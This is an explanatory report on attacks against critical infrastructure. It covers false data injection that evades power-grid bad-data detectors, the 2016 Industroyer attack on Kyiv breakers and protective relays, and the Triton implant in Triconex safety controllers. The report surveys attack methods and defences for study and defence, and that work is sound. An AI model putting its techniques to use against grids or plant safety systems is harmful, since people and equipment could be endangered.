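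Targeting specific angles takes more work. Falsifying one chosen angle in the 300-bus network usually required tampering with about ten meters, and never more than 27 if the attacker let other angles change too. Falsifying ten chosen angles required tampering with 60 to 140.

These figures apply to an attacker who can choose the meters. An intruder limited to whichever meters are accessible is much worse off. With a random 30% of the meters, the chance of finding any undetectable attack was about 60% in the 300-bus network and 10% in a 118-bus one. The intruder needed about 70% of the meters in either network to have a better than 60% chance of falsifying one particular angle.

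### A test on real control software

In *A Cyber Security Study of a SCADA Energy Management System* (2010), Teixeira, Dán and colleagues attacked commercial control-room software running a virtual network of 14 substations and 27 buses. The software solved the nonlinear equations, but the researchers designed their attack with the simple linear model and ignored the grid's current state. They wanted to see how large an error they could introduce this way.

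The researchers targeted the flow reading on a line between two substations with a nominal flow of 260 MW. When they changed only that reading, the software accepted errors of up to 20 MW but detected and removed the false reading when the error was above 30 MW. They then changed seven readings together, in the proportions that the linear model gave.

| Error added (MW) | Contingency warnings | False reading (MW, rounded) | Software's estimate (MW, rounded) |
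|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −15 | −15 |
| 50 | 2 | 35 | 36 |
| 100 | 10 | 85 | 87 |
| 150 | 27 | 135 | 138 |
| 200 | – | 185 | None |

An error of 150 MW, more than half the line's nominal flow, raised no bad-data alarm. At 200 MW the calculation no longer converged on an answer, which control room staff would presumably notice.

Staff might have noticed the attack earlier. The contingency warnings come from a program that simulates the failure of individual components and reports which failures would cause trouble. The increase from 2 warnings to 27 could have made staff suspicious, or it could have led them to reroute power unnecessarily. To add 100 MW to the target reading, the attackers also had to raise one of the other six readings from 40 to 314 MW, a much larger change.

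The seven readings came from five substations. One device usually collects all the readings in a substation, so an attacker would have to take over five devices. The experiment doesn't show how hard that would be, because the researchers changed the values directly in the software's database. They also gave their attacker detailed knowledge of the network, and they concede that someone with such resources could probably do more damage in other ways.

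### What changes under the nonlinear model

In the full equations, known as the AC model, the flow on a line is proportional to the sine of the angle difference if voltages are normal and the line has no resistance. For small angles the sine is nearly equal to the angle, so an attack based on a linear model can work on software that uses the nonlinear equations.

In the three-bus grid, with angles in radians, the earlier attack raised one reading by 0.3 and lowered another by 0.3. Under the sine formula the altered readings no longer fit perfectly, but $J$ rises only to about 0.07, far below the alarm threshold of 3.84. Changes of 0.8 would raise $J$ to about 7 and set off the alarm. Changes of 1.0 would make the first reading 1.1, a flow the line can't carry at any angle because a sine never exceeds 1.

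In *Designing False Data Injection Attacks Penetrating AC-based Bad Data Detection System*, Tran, Pota and colleagues (2020) generated 100 linear attacks at random for a nine-bus network and fed the altered readings into PowerFactory, a commercial package. None succeeded. In 46 cases the calculation failed to converge, and in the other 54 bad-data detection caught the attack. Teixeira and colleagues had aimed at a single line and increased the error in steps, which may explain much of the difference in results. The two teams also used different software, so neither result gives a general limit for linear attacks.

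An attacker can avoid the problem by using the nonlinear equations. If $h$ is the function that gives the readings for any state of the grid, the necessary change is

$$a = h(\hat{x}+c) - h(\hat{x})$$

The current state $\hat{x}$ doesn't cancel out as it does in the linear model, so the attacker has to collect genuine readings and estimate the state before falsifying anything. *Vulnerability Analysis and Consequences of False Data Injection Attack* (Liang, Sankar and Kosut, 2015) found that a local estimate from a few meters is enough.

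Tran and colleagues also designed a nonlinear attack that passed the PowerFactory check. They confined it to an area whose boundary buses all had generators or customers. At a bus with neither, inflow must equal outflow, so an attacker who falsifies the flow on one line must also falsify the flow on another, and the attack spreads. The attacker must still know the layout of the area and be able to read and overwrite its measurements, for example after taking over an operator's computer.

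### Attackers who do not know the network

*Comprehensive Survey and Taxonomies of False Injection Attacks in Smart Grid* (Reda, Anwar and Mahmood, 2021) separates attacks that require knowledge of the network's layout from "blind" attacks, in which the attacker infers the necessary information from past readings.

*Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (Islam, Kurban and colleagues, November 2026) tested an attacker who sees only the sensors they already control and knows nothing about the operator's detectors. The attack program first estimates from past readings how power responds to voltage angles and magnitudes. It then trains two neural networks against each other, one to generate false readings and the other to tell them from real ones.

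The researchers simulated the 300-bus network with a year of hourly demand from PJM, an American grid operator. On average, the attack evaded ten machine-learning detectors 84% of the time and distorted the control centre's estimate of where customers were using power by 22% on the researchers' measure. It passed the chi-square test 83% of the time and the largest normalized residual test 86% of the time. These ordinary tests therefore caught about one attempt in six, whereas they cannot detect an attacker with an exact model. The averages cover four levels of access, from a tenth of the sensors to all of them, and few intruders would control every sensor.

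### Whether false readings can damage a grid

To overload a line, an attacker must make the control centre send too much power through it. False readings make customers seem to be using power in other places, so a busy line appears to have spare capacity. The dispatch program, which sets each generator to its cheapest safe output, then increases the actual flow on that line. Liang and colleagues produced overloads this way on a 24-bus network, though having to avoid suspicious shifts in demand limited the attacks considerably. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Vulnerability Assessment of Large-scale Power Systems to False Data Injection Attacks*, found attacks that overloaded lines in a 118-bus network and in a 2,383-bus model of the Polish grid.

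The same group later published the main case against the threat. *N-1 Reliability Makes It Difficult for False Data Injection Attacks to Cause Physical Consequences* (Chu et al., 2020) argues that attacks designed around a simplified dispatch program don't work on a realistically operated grid. Operators normally follow the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to stay within its limits after the loss of any one line, transformer or generator. The dispatch program therefore leaves spare capacity on the lines, which an attacker has to use up before anything overloads.

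They tested this on an artificial 2,000-bus grid laid out across Texas. At peak demand its most heavily used branch, a transformer, ran at 77% of its limit. An attacker using the simplified program expected to overload the transformer, but the attack did not change the real flow. The researchers then gave the attacker complete knowledge of the control centre's procedures and targeted the five busiest branches. They found no overload, even when they let the false readings change the apparent demand at each bus by up to 90%.

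The attacks could do harm only after something else had failed. The researchers picked 25 cases in which the loss of one branch would bring another to at least 90% of its short-term limit, and attacks pushed the second branch over the limit in eight of them. Most of the overloads were below 10%. A line takes time to heat up and trip, so staff might fix the original fault first. The attacker would also have to disconnect the right branch or wait for it to fail. Chu and colleagues point out that someone able to disconnect lines could black out the grid without falsifying any readings.

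They also stress how much effort an attack takes. In one example, the attacker had to falsify the state of 250 buses, which meant controlling measurements across more than 800, almost half the system. Another attack in their results overloads the same line by 8% by falsifying the state of 90 buses, which still requires a lot of access, though much less than the first.

But lines do fail by accident, and the N-1 rule exists to make such failures harmless. In one simulated attack, the control centre's screens indicated that the grid could survive any single failure, so staff would have had no reason to prepare. In fact, one failure would have left a line at 112% of its limit and overloaded four others. The group's earlier paper on the Texas grid, *Vulnerability Assessment of N-1 Reliable Power Systems to False Data Injection Attacks* (2019), presents these overloads as a vulnerability, while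 the 2020 paper treats them as evidence of resilience.

The Texas model also had plenty of spare capacity. Drayer and Routtenberg (2018) note in *Detection of False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grids* that operators often run modern grids close to their limits to save money, which would leave an attacker less margin to overcome. An attack could also do harm without causing an overload. Tran and colleagues suggest that staff who see a false surge might disconnect a healthy line.

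The 2020 paper makes a strong case that false readings alone would rarely break equipment on a well-run grid. It is less reassuring about an attacker who combines false readings with a physical fault.

### Protected meters and a changing network

Operators can prevent the attack completely by protecting enough meters to determine every angle. Adding ordinary meters helps less. Teixeira and colleagues calculated that if operators measured everything they could in the network they studied, an attacker would need to alter more readings, but every reading that had been open to attack would remain so. The best-protected readings were those determined by physical facts, such as the zero net flow at a junction with no customers or generators, because no intruder can alter those facts.

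Full protection is expensive, so Chu and colleagues suggest encrypting the readings around the most vulnerable lines and giving those lines lower limits in the dispatch program.

Another defence is to change the network so that the attacker's model goes out of date. Suppose the operators of the three-bus grid adjust the line between buses 1 and 2 so that it carries half as much power again at the same angle difference. The consistency check becomes

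$$\frac{P_{12}}{1.5}-P_{13}+P_{23}=0$$

An attacker who doesn't know this still adds 0.3 to the first reading and subtracts 0.3 from the third. The sum is now off by $0.2-0.3=-0.1$, and $J$ rises to about 10, which sets off the alarm.

Teixeira and colleagues proved that, in the linearised model, a change to the network can expose an attack only if the change affects the flow readings that the attacker alters. Operators who don't know the target would therefore have to adjust lines across the grid. They would also have to keep adjusting them, since a patient attacker could learn the new relationships from new readings.

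### Detectors that learn

Even perfectly consistent false readings may describe unusual grid behaviour. Drayer and Routtenberg built a detector that relies on neighbouring buses normally having similar voltages, and it caught previously undetectable attacks on a 14-bus network. Other researchers compare the estimate of the grid's state with a demand forecast or with the previous estimate, though small, gradual changes can evade the second comparison.

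Machine-learning detectors look for unusual patterns more generally. Sayghe, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks*, explain that some older statistical methods fail if the attacker replaces current readings with past ones that have the same distribution. Learned detectors do better in many published tests, but they often need examples of attacks to train on, and real ones are hard to obtain.

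In *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (October 2026), Liu, Wu and Liu trained a neural network to detect attacks of the classic form $a = Hc$. It detected almost all of these attacks, but essentially none of the false readings generated by three kinds of attacking neural network.

The made-up readings had a different weakness, which was too little random noise. A neural network trained to reproduce past readings learns their regular patterns but not the noise of each meter. On a 118-bus power grid, the typical value of $J$ was 355 for genuine readings and between 8 and 16 for false ones. The usual test rejects only high values and caught at most 5% of the attacks. A test that also rejected unusually low values caught 89% to 99%, with false alarms about 4% of the time. Detection fell to about 70% in a trial where the meters' errors were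 correlated.

The researchers excluded attackers who adapt to the new test. Such an attacker could try adding artificial noise of the right size. The test also can't detect the classic attack, which leaves $J$ unchanged. It would probably miss many attacks like the one by Islam and colleagues, which alters genuine readings and so keeps much of their noise.

*Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor, 2025) considers attackers who tailor their readings to a machine-learning detector. A small extra change to an attack that already passes the residual test can hide it from the detector as well. The proposed defence replaces the single detector with a changing pool of them, so that if readings are tailored to one model, others are likely to flag them. In simulations it identified such attacks with up to 94.2% accuracy,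 and with more than 99% when the operators also changed the network's physical settings. Because the defence relies on unpredictability, an attacker who obtained the whole pool could presumably tailor readings to all of it, though that would be harder.

A single detector that never changes is a poor defence against an attacker who knows how it works. Changing the detectors helps in simulation, but that result is much weaker than the guarantee a full set of protected meters gives.

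### The public record

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of false data injection against a working grid's state estimation. Sayghe and colleagues introduce the subject with the Ukrainian blackouts of 2015 and 2016, but in both cases the attackers cut the power by opening circuit breakers.

The lack of known cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried false data injection, because a successful attack sets off no alarm and staff could blame its effects on a poor demand forecast. It is stronger evidence that no such attack has caused a major blackout, since investigators would have examined the control centre's data afterwards. The Ukrainian attackers had less reason to falsify meter readings once they could operate the breakers directly.

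## Ukraine 2016: an attempt to disable protective relays during a blackout

In December 2016, attackers opened the circuit breakers at a transmission substation near Kyiv, cutting power to part of the city for about an hour. They also tried to disable four of the station's protective relays but failed because of a programming mistake. Joe Slowik, an analyst at Dragos, argued in 2019 that the blackout was only a first step and that the attackers wanted crews to switch the equipment back on while its protection was off.

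### The blackout

C4ISRNET's *Hackers’ methods feel familiar in Ukraine power grid cyberattack* describes the North substation as stepping power down from 330 kilovolts for Kyiv's distribution network. The substation lost power at 23:53 on 17 December. UNIAN's *Serious power failure reported in Kyiv region over weekend, reasons named* cites figures from Ukrenergo, the national grid operator, of 144.9 MW of load lost in the city and 58 MW in the surrounding region. The Kyiv pumped-storage power plant also lost its supply, including the electricity for its own equipment.

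According to *A Tale of Two Industroyers* (Salazar, Castro and colleagues, 2024), the blackout affected a fifth of Kyiv. *Cybersecurity in Power Grids* (2026) reports 225,000 affected customers, but that is suspiciously close to the figure it gives for an attack on Ukraine's grid a year earlier.

Ukrenergo's head, Vsevolod Kovalchuk, wrote that staff promptly switched the equipment to manual operation and began restoring the supply 30 minutes later. Interfax-Ukraine's *Overnight loss of power in parts of Kyiv city, region* (2016) reports that they had fully restored it within an hour and a quarter. Manual operation let staff work the breakers without the computers the attackers had got into.

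The 2015 attack kept the power off for up to six hours, according to SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage*. The attackers took over the operators' screens and opened the breakers one by one, whereas in 2016 they used a program to open them.

In January 2017 Ukrenergo confirmed to Reuters that a cyberattack had caused the second blackout (Polityuk, Vukmanovic and Jewkes, 2017, *Ukraine's power outage was a cyber attack*). Slowik (2018) reconstructs the break-in from logs in *Anatomy of an attack*. The attackers had entered the office network by October 2016 at the latest and reached the control network in early December. In mid-December they tried a single administrator password on more than 100 machines. Until the last step they relied almost entirely on stolen passwords and ordinary Windows tools. Most analysts attribute both attacks to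 Sandworm, a group within Russian military intelligence. Dragos calls the 2016 attackers Electrum.

### What the malware did

The Slovak security company ESET named the malware Industroyer, and Dragos named it CRASHOVERRIDE. ESET's first analysis, Cherepanov's *WIN32/INDUSTROYER* (2017), describes a launcher and four interchangeable components, each written for a different communication standard in the power industry. All four components can open circuit breakers, some by sending commands from a control room to distant substations and others by working inside a substation.

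Most of the components first stopped the utility's own control program or occupied its communication ports, so that staff could not countermand the malware's orders from their screens. Some then indefinitely repeated the order to open the breakers. If someone closed a breaker remotely, the malware would open it again.

After a delay, the launcher started a wiper, a program that destroys data. It stopped the infected computers from restarting and deleted the files that describe how a substation's equipment is set up. Staff without copies elsewhere would have had to rebuild these settings. Staff would also have been unable to monitor the substation's equipment, because the wiped computers were the ones that communicated with it.

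A separate program targeted Siemens Siprotec protective relays through a flaw that Siemens had fixed in 2015, though many utilities had not installed the fix. Greenberg (2019), in *New clues show how Russia’s grid hackers aimed for physical destruction*, explains that a single message could put a relay into a dormant state meant for software updates, where it would stay until somebody restarted it by hand.

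Unlike the refinery's shut-off valve, a breaker generally stays in its current position when the device controlling it stops working. The equipment would therefore have kept running, or come back on, without that relay's protection. Operators would normally see a modern relay's failure in the control room, but the wiper had attacked the computers that would have displayed it.

Salazar and colleagues ran the malware against simulated substations and real devices. The component for use inside substations had no physical effect on two Siemens devices and worked on an ABB device only when that device was in test mode. The researchers infer that the attackers built the component for particular ABB equipment, and that they either had tried it only in a laboratory or knew that a device at the substation had been left in test mode.

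### Slowik's reading

Dragos' first report on the malware, *CRASHOVERRIDE* (2017), mentioned that disabling relays could make an outage worse. In 2018 Slowik discussed the relay program as a way to impede recovery and interfere with the operators' control. His 2019 paper for Dragos, *Reassessing the 2016 Ukraine Electric Power Event as a Protection-Focused Attack*, treated the relays as central to the attackers' plan.

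The argument that the attackers wanted more than a blackout rests mainly on the order of events, which Dragos worked out from Ukrenergo's network logs. The attackers first opened every breaker in the station, which was enough to cause the blackout. They then wiped the station's computers, and finally tried to disable the protective relays.

Slowik thinks the attackers expected Ukrenergo's engineers to respond as they did, by hurrying to the equipment and restoring power by hand. With the relays dormant and the screens blank, nobody would have known that the overcurrent protection was missing. When the utility restored power, a surge could have damaged a transformer or a line and perhaps injured the crew. SecurityWeek quotes the paper's estimate that the outage might then have lasted "months or longer".

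But disabling a relay does harm only if something goes wrong while it is disabled. A sound transformer briefly draws a large current when it is re-energized, and engineers set relays to tolerate this. Ukrenergo's crews restored the whole station that night with its relays still working, and there is no public report that any tripped. Unless the attackers had a way to cause a fault, they were counting on an overload or a mistake during a hurried restoration. Backup relays might have caught either one. Slowik concedes that, because a transmission grid has other safeguards, it is unclear whether the plan could have worked.

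### Why the relay program failed

The program built its messages correctly but reversed the order of the numbers in each relay's network address, so the messages went to unrelated addresses. The attackers had also written the list of targets into the program, so according to Slowik they could not have worked around the mistake that night by supplying a corrected list. Greenberg's article is vaguer and suggests a network configuration error.

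It is hard to credit Ukrenergo's defences with the failure of the relay attack. A test against one real relay would have revealed the mistake, and the attackers could have corrected it in minutes. Slowik's later slides, *Thrice Is Nice*, point to signs of rushed development but still conclude that the attackers were probably trying to destroy equipment.

The relay attack may also have come too late. Greenberg writes that the wiper ran an hour after the breakers opened, while Slowik's 2018 paper gives two hours for the samples it covers. Power was fully back after 75 minutes, so if the delay was two hours, the wiper and the relay program both ran after the blackout had ended. The schedule makes more sense if the attackers expected another outage like the one in 2015, with crews still restoring power several hours later.

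Slowik lists a launcher set for 22:27 UTC, or 00:27 in Kyiv, when the power had already been off for half an hour. Either another copy opened the breakers first or the analysts have the time zone wrong.

### Two other readings

Joe Weiss, a control systems engineer who has long campaigned about Aurora, wrote in Control Global in 2025 that the attackers tried to reclose breakers to damage equipment, as the Idaho team had done by reconnecting a generator out of step with the grid. He makes the claim in one sentence and gives no evidence for it.

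The code provides some evidence for this. In laboratory tests, one component sent each breaker 36 commands in quick succession, alternating between open and close. Salazar and colleagues think this may have been meant to damage the breaker or connected equipment. The attackers could also configure another component to keep alternating between the two commands for as long as it ran.

An Aurora attack, however, needs a running machine on the far side of the breaker, and public descriptions of the North substation mention mostly customers. The pumped-storage plant is a possible exception. Such plants often pump at night, using their machines as very large motors, and a badly timed reconnection can damage a motor too. It is not public whether any were running at 23:53. The attackers also left their attempt to disable the relays until last. For an Aurora attack, they would have wanted to disable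 any synchronism checks before operating the breakers.

The simpler reading is that the attackers wanted a long blackout. *Cybersecurity in Power Grids* describes the attack in roughly this way, as an outage followed by the removal of the tools for ending it. This fits the group's record, since in 2015 it had also disabled backup power supplies and communication equipment. This reading can also explain the relay program, because a crew that noticed the dormant relays would have had to restart each one by hand before it could safely close the breakers. A crew that rushed to close the breakers without doing this would have been in danger, and the attackers may not have cared whether the program caused delay or harm.

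A second timed attack also supports the simpler reading. The attackers compiled one copy of the malware before the first blackout and set it to run on the morning of 20 December. They would have had less to gain from it if they expected the station to be wrecked by then, though it may have been a fallback or been aimed at other equipment.

Better evidence would separate the three readings fairly cleanly:

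| Evidence | Longer blackout | Re-energizing without protection | Out-of-phase closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders to the breakers | Open | Open | Open and close in turn |
| When to disable the relays | Before crews can restore power | After the outage starts, before crews restore power | Before the breakers start switching |
| Which relays | Those that carry remote commands | Those that guard lines and transformers against excess current | Those that check synchronism |
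| What the breakers connect | Customers | Equipment with weak backup protection | Running generators or large motors |

The commands sent to the breakers would be the most useful evidence for deciding between the three readings, but they were in configuration files that researchers do not have. Salazar and colleagues say that without these files nobody can tell whether the malware only opened the breakers or also closed them again. Nor has anyone published what the four relays protected. The remaining evidence is the timing, which counts against Weiss's reading but does little to distinguish between the other two. The timing comes from logs that Dragos obtained from a government body it declined to name, so outsiders can't check it.

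Slowik's account is plausible, and it is the only one of the three that explains why the attackers would target relays in particular. The evidence that they tried to disable the protective relays is much stronger than the evidence that they had a workable plan to destroy the station.

### Later attacks in Ukraine

In April 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukrainian operators discovered a successor, Industroyer2. It used only one of the four communication standards and contained a fixed list of 68 breakers, apparently in three substations. In October 2022, Sandworm got into a utility's control software and used the software's scripting feature, rather than special malware, probably to send the commands to open the breakers. The resulting outage coincided with missile strikes on Ukrainian infrastructure.

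The security company Mandiant investigated the October attack. In *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology*, its analysts Proska, Wolfram and colleagues (2023) found that the group's attacks had become narrower. The 2015 and 2016 attacks each combined several kinds of disruption, including the 2016 attempt to disable the Siemens relays. Industroyer2 lacked many of these and no longer had a built-in wiper, although the attackers deployed separate wipers alongside it. In October, two days after the outage, they wiped office computers but not the control system.

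Proska and colleagues attribute the change mainly to the pace of wartime operations, and estimate that the attackers may have prepared the October attack in as little as two months. They also see it as a sign of what Russian military intelligence most wants from such attacks. That would support the simpler reading of 2016, but only weakly, because by late 2022 Russia was destroying power equipment with missiles and had less need to do so through relays. The group also may not have lost interest in protection systems. Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* attributes the December 2025 attack on Polish energy sites to Electrum, with moderate confidence.

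## Triton: how the safety controllers were reprogrammed

In 2017 attackers put their own code into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The code gave them a way to rewrite the program that decides when to shut the plant down, whereas the relay program in Ukraine could only have stopped relays from working. The malware is better known as Triton, but Dragos calls it TRISIS and describes it as the first publicly known to target a safety instrumented system (SIS). According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), the attackers used it in June and again in August, and bugs in it led to the automatic shutdown that exposed them. The US government attributes Triton to a Russian state research institute.

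### Three processors and a key

The plant used Triconex controllers from Schneider Electric. *Tricon V10 Conformance to Regulatory Guide 1.152* (2010) explains how a controller of the same generation works. Invensys, the earlier manufacturer of Triconex controllers, filed the document with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

Each of the controller's three processors reads all the sensors through its own channel and stores the readings in a table. The processors then exchange tables over an internal link. If one table contains a different value, the value in the other two replaces it. The processors run the safety program on the corrected readings and compare their results. Small differences are normal because the processors don't read the sensors at exactly the same moment, so the controller looks for repeated disagreement before it treats a processor as faulty. It can keep running on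 two processors, or even one, so a technician who pulls out the wrong processor sets off an alarm but doesn't shut down the plant.

Schneider Electric says these controllers have run for more than a billion hours with no failure on demand and are certified up to SIL 3. An hour without a demand doesn't test the protection, so the record contains far fewer tests than hours. If each controller faced one demand every ten years, as in the earlier refinery example, a billion hours would include about 11,000 demands. With no failures, that many demands would support a probability of failure on demand below about 0.0003, with 95% confidence. That is within the SIL 3 band, but the estimate covers only the kinds of failure that could have occurred during those hours.

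A physical keyswitch on the front of the controller sets what other computers may do to it.

| Position | Effect |
|---|---|
| RUN | Other computers can read data but not change anything |
| REMOTE | Other computers can also change values that engineers have marked as changeable |
| PROGRAM | Engineers can load a new safety program |
| STOP | The safety program stops |

Staff should normally leave the controller's key switch in RUN and lock the key away. The NRC's *Resolution of Comments by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation* calls the switch a physical interlock and notes that engineers can set up a control room warning that comes on when the switch is not in RUN. But staff at the Saudi plant had left the switch in PROGRAM while the plant was running.

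The switch has three sets of contacts, one for each processor, and the processors vote on its position, so a single broken contact does no harm. The vote doesn't protect against someone leaving the key in PROGRAM, because all three processors then read the position correctly and agree. For this kind of mistake, the Invensys filing relies on the plant's own procedures. It defines security as protection against "a predictable set of nonmalicious acts", such as operator errors, because separate regulations covered cyberattacks on nuclear plants.

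### From the office network to the controllers

The attackers began in the company's office network. They were there for at least a year before they reached the SIS, according to findings by the security company Mandiant cited in *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022). *TRITON* (Di Pinto, Dragoni and Carcano, 2018) describes the methods of this first stage as well documented and easy to detect. The attackers then moved to the plant network through computers connected to both networks.

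On the plant network, the attackers got into the distributed control system, which runs the process in normal operation, and reached the engineering workstation, the ordinary computer from which engineers program the safety controllers. Many plants put the control system and the safety instrumented system on one network because this saves wiring and lets operators see the safety sensors' readings on their usual screens. Jeffries and colleagues say that the Saudi plant had not properly separated the two systems.

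It is less clear how the malware got onto the workstation. Di Pinto and colleagues think the attackers probably tricked an engineer into opening it. FireEye said in a report quoted by CircleID's *Triton Cyberattack Causes Disruption to Critical Infrastructure* (2017) that the attackers had remote access to the workstation and deployed the malware from there. FireEye's version is probably more reliable, since its subsidiary Mandiant had investigated the incident on site.

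The attackers disguised the malware as the manufacturer's program for reading controller logs. It sent the controllers the same kinds of messages as the genuine engineering software. The manufacturer had never published the format of these messages, so the attackers had to work it out, but the controllers did not require a sender to prove its identity. Engineers could have restricted which computers could connect, but that would have been little help against an attacker using the engineers' own workstation.

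*MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019), an analysis by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes how the malware altered the controller. The malware added a small program alongside the plant's safety program, which kept running. The added program exploited a flaw to gain access to the firmware, the controller's built-in operating software, and placed code called an implant in the firmware's memory. It also disabled a self-check that would have detected the change to the firmware. Finally, the malware replaced the added program with one that did nothing.

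The implant waited for messages from the attackers, who could use it to read or change the controller's memory, or to run further code. Until they used it, the plant's safety program worked as before. A proof test before then would presumably have found nothing wrong, because the valves would have closed at the right pressure. A full reset of the controller would have removed the implant, but nobody had a reason to do one.

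Once the implant was in place, turning the key back to RUN would not have kept the attackers out. According to the Invensys filing, the processors read the key's position as a number, and their software uses that number to determine which messages to refuse. The key doesn't disconnect anything, so an attacker who has changed the software can make it ignore the number.

The attackers therefore got past four barriers:

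| Step | What should have stopped them | Why it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Office network to plant network | Separate networks | Some computers were connected to both |
| Plant network to engineering workstation | A workstation connected only to the safety network | The attackers could reach it remotely |
| Workstation to controller | The key in RUN | Staff had left it in PROGRAM |
| Added program to firmware | Limits on what a program may change | A flaw in the firmware let the program exceed them |

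### The dispute over a flaw

Dragos wrote in December 2017 that Triton used "no inherent vulnerability" in the manufacturer's products, and argued that the attackers had understood how the controllers worked and used their normal functions. SecurityWeek reports that Schneider Electric, the manufacturer, at first believed this too, but later told customers that Triton had exploited a flaw in older versions. The company gave details at a conference in January 2018. According to CyberScoop, it was a previously unknown flaw in the controller's firmware.

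Each description fits a different part of the attack. The attackers could load the added program without exploiting a flaw, because the controller's key switch was set to PROGRAM and the controller accepted programs from anyone who could reach it, but they needed a flaw to change the firmware. Dragos had not received two of the malware's files, and CISA's later analysis shows that one of them contained the code for exploiting the flaw. The security company Midnight Blue, which also lacked that file, likewise concluded in a January 2018 analysis on samvartaka's site that Triton used no unknown flaw.

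People also differ on what counts as a vulnerability. Dragos described two built-in accounts that customers could not remove from older Triconex software, and explained that they provided access in an emergency. Many security specialists would call such accounts vulnerabilities, along with a controller's acceptance of a new safety program without checking who sent it. Di Pinto and colleagues found no sign that Triton used the accounts.

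Schneider Electric maintains that the attack would have failed if the plant had followed its security advice. The company has an interest in saying so, but an advisory from ICS-CERT, the US government's industrial security team, confirms that the malware needed the key in PROGRAM. But engineers at every plant have to turn the key to PROGRAM whenever they change the safety program, and an attacker who already controlled the workstation could have waited for them to do so. Because of the flaw, a short period in PROGRAM was enough to get lasting control, whereas the attacker's access would otherwise have ended when the engineers turned the key back.

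The flaw affected only certain firmware versions for one processor model, and Schneider Electric fixed it in June 2018. The FBI noted in 2022 that older versions were still in use.

### Why three processors gave no protection

Two-out-of-three voting cannot detect a change that is the same in all three processors. The controller's network module sends a copy of each incoming message to every processor, so a new program reaches all of them.

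Suppose the safety controller in the refinery example should shut down the plant at 25 bar, and the pressure has risen to 28 bar. The table compares an accidental change to one processor's pressure limit with a deliberate change to all three.

| Limits in the three processors (bar) | Votes at 28 bar | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25 | 3 for a trip | The plant shuts down |
| 25, 25, 40 | 2 for a trip, 1 against | The plant shuts down, and the disagreement reveals a fault |
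| 40, 40, 40 | 3 against a trip | The plant keeps running, and no fault appears |

An accident would hardly ever produce the last row, because the same part of the memory would have to change in the same way in three separate processors. But engineers produce it every time they load a new limit, and the controller has to allow this so that they can update the safety program. Voting can confirm that the three processors agree, but it doesn't check whether the engineers approved the program they are running.

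A comparison between a controller's three processors seems to have exposed the attack. Midnight Blue reports that the shutdown followed a failed validation check among them. The FBI says that several controllers detected an anomaly caused by bugs in the malware. The U.S. Department of Justice says that deploying Triton caused a fault, which led to two automatic emergency shutdowns. Because the controllers were fail-safe, the malware's bugs had the same effect as a serious hardware fault.

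None of these accounts fully explains the shutdowns. A controller that can run on two processors should not stop because one processor differs from the others. The malware could try several times to load its program, and in CISA's tests, more than one attempt made at least one processor fail. MITRE, an American research organisation that catalogues cyberattacks, records that the attackers loaded programs onto the controllers in several rounds. Repeated attempts could therefore have disabled more than one processor in the same controller and shut it down. But Jeffries and colleagues refer only to a failed "code validation", which might have been a different check.

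If bugs did cause the shutdowns, the check would not have protected against better software. CISA's testers fixed known bugs in the implant and showed that an attacker could then run any code on a controller. Di Pinto and colleagues got their own program to work on a Triconex controller in their laboratory. They estimated that the necessary equipment cost $5,000 to $10,000, and concluded that creating Triton had not required the resources of a state.

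### The missing payload

Nobody has publicly reported finding the code the attackers intended to run through the implant. Midnight Blue thinks this is because the plant discovered the attackers while they were still preparing the code. In 2017, Dragos assumed that the two files it hadn't seen contained a replacement safety program, but CISA later found that they contained the installer and the implant. These files gave the attackers control of the safety system, but they don't show what the attackers planned to do with it.

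Dragos outlined two possible uses, the easier of which was to shut the plant down, either by triggering a false trip or by making staff doubt the safety system. For this, an attacker would need only limited knowledge of the plant, since almost any noticeable change could lead to a long investigation.

FireEye thought it unlikely that the attackers' goal was a shutdown. According to Tripwire's *New Triton Attack Framework Targeting ICS Systems*, FireEye reasoned that the attackers could already have stopped the plant from the control system, but they went on to attack the safety controllers. In a passage quoted by Security Affairs, FireEye concluded with "moderate confidence" that the attackers were developing a way to cause physical damage and had shut the plant down by accident.

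This argument isn't conclusive. A shutdown that began in the safety system might have lasted longer, because staff would have hesitated to restart a plant whose protection they didn't trust. But the malware was built to stay hidden, which would have been of little use to an attacker who wanted staff to lose confidence in the safety system. It removed traces of its installer, and the implant did nothing until someone contacted it.

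The more dangerous use was to remove the protection and then drive the process into an unsafe state. Dragos thought this would be much harder. The attackers would have to know where in the process the loss of a trip would lead to damage, and whether relief valves or other mechanical safeguards would still prevent it. Dragos doubted they could learn all this by spying on the network. They would also have to write software for that one plant and stay undetected while doing so. Because engineers design each SIS for a particular process, the attackers could reuse little of this work at another site.

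Andrea Carcano of Nozomi Networks, one of the researchers behind the laboratory test, disagreed, saying the attackers "could have just as easily succeeded in injecting the final payload". The test supports this only as far as getting code onto a controller. The laboratory controller wasn't connected to a chemical process, so the test couldn't show how hard it would be to cause an explosion or a toxic release, which was Dragos's point.

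Dragos may still have overestimated the difficulty for these attackers. They had spent a long time in the company's networks and had access to the control system as well as the SIS. Midnight Blue says an attacker could learn how a process works from sources such as control system data, plant documents and device configurations. Disabling every trip would also take less knowledge than subtly changing one, although it might be easier to notice.

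CISA thought it very likely that the attackers had developed a second piece of malware for the control system, to use together with Triton, but investigators never found one. The only hint in the code is a supporting file with error-checking functions that Triton didn't need, some of them for other industrial equipment. CISA considered that these functions might come from a companion attack but said it had no hard evidence. Programmers often reuse files from earlier projects, so the extra functions could easily be left over from one.

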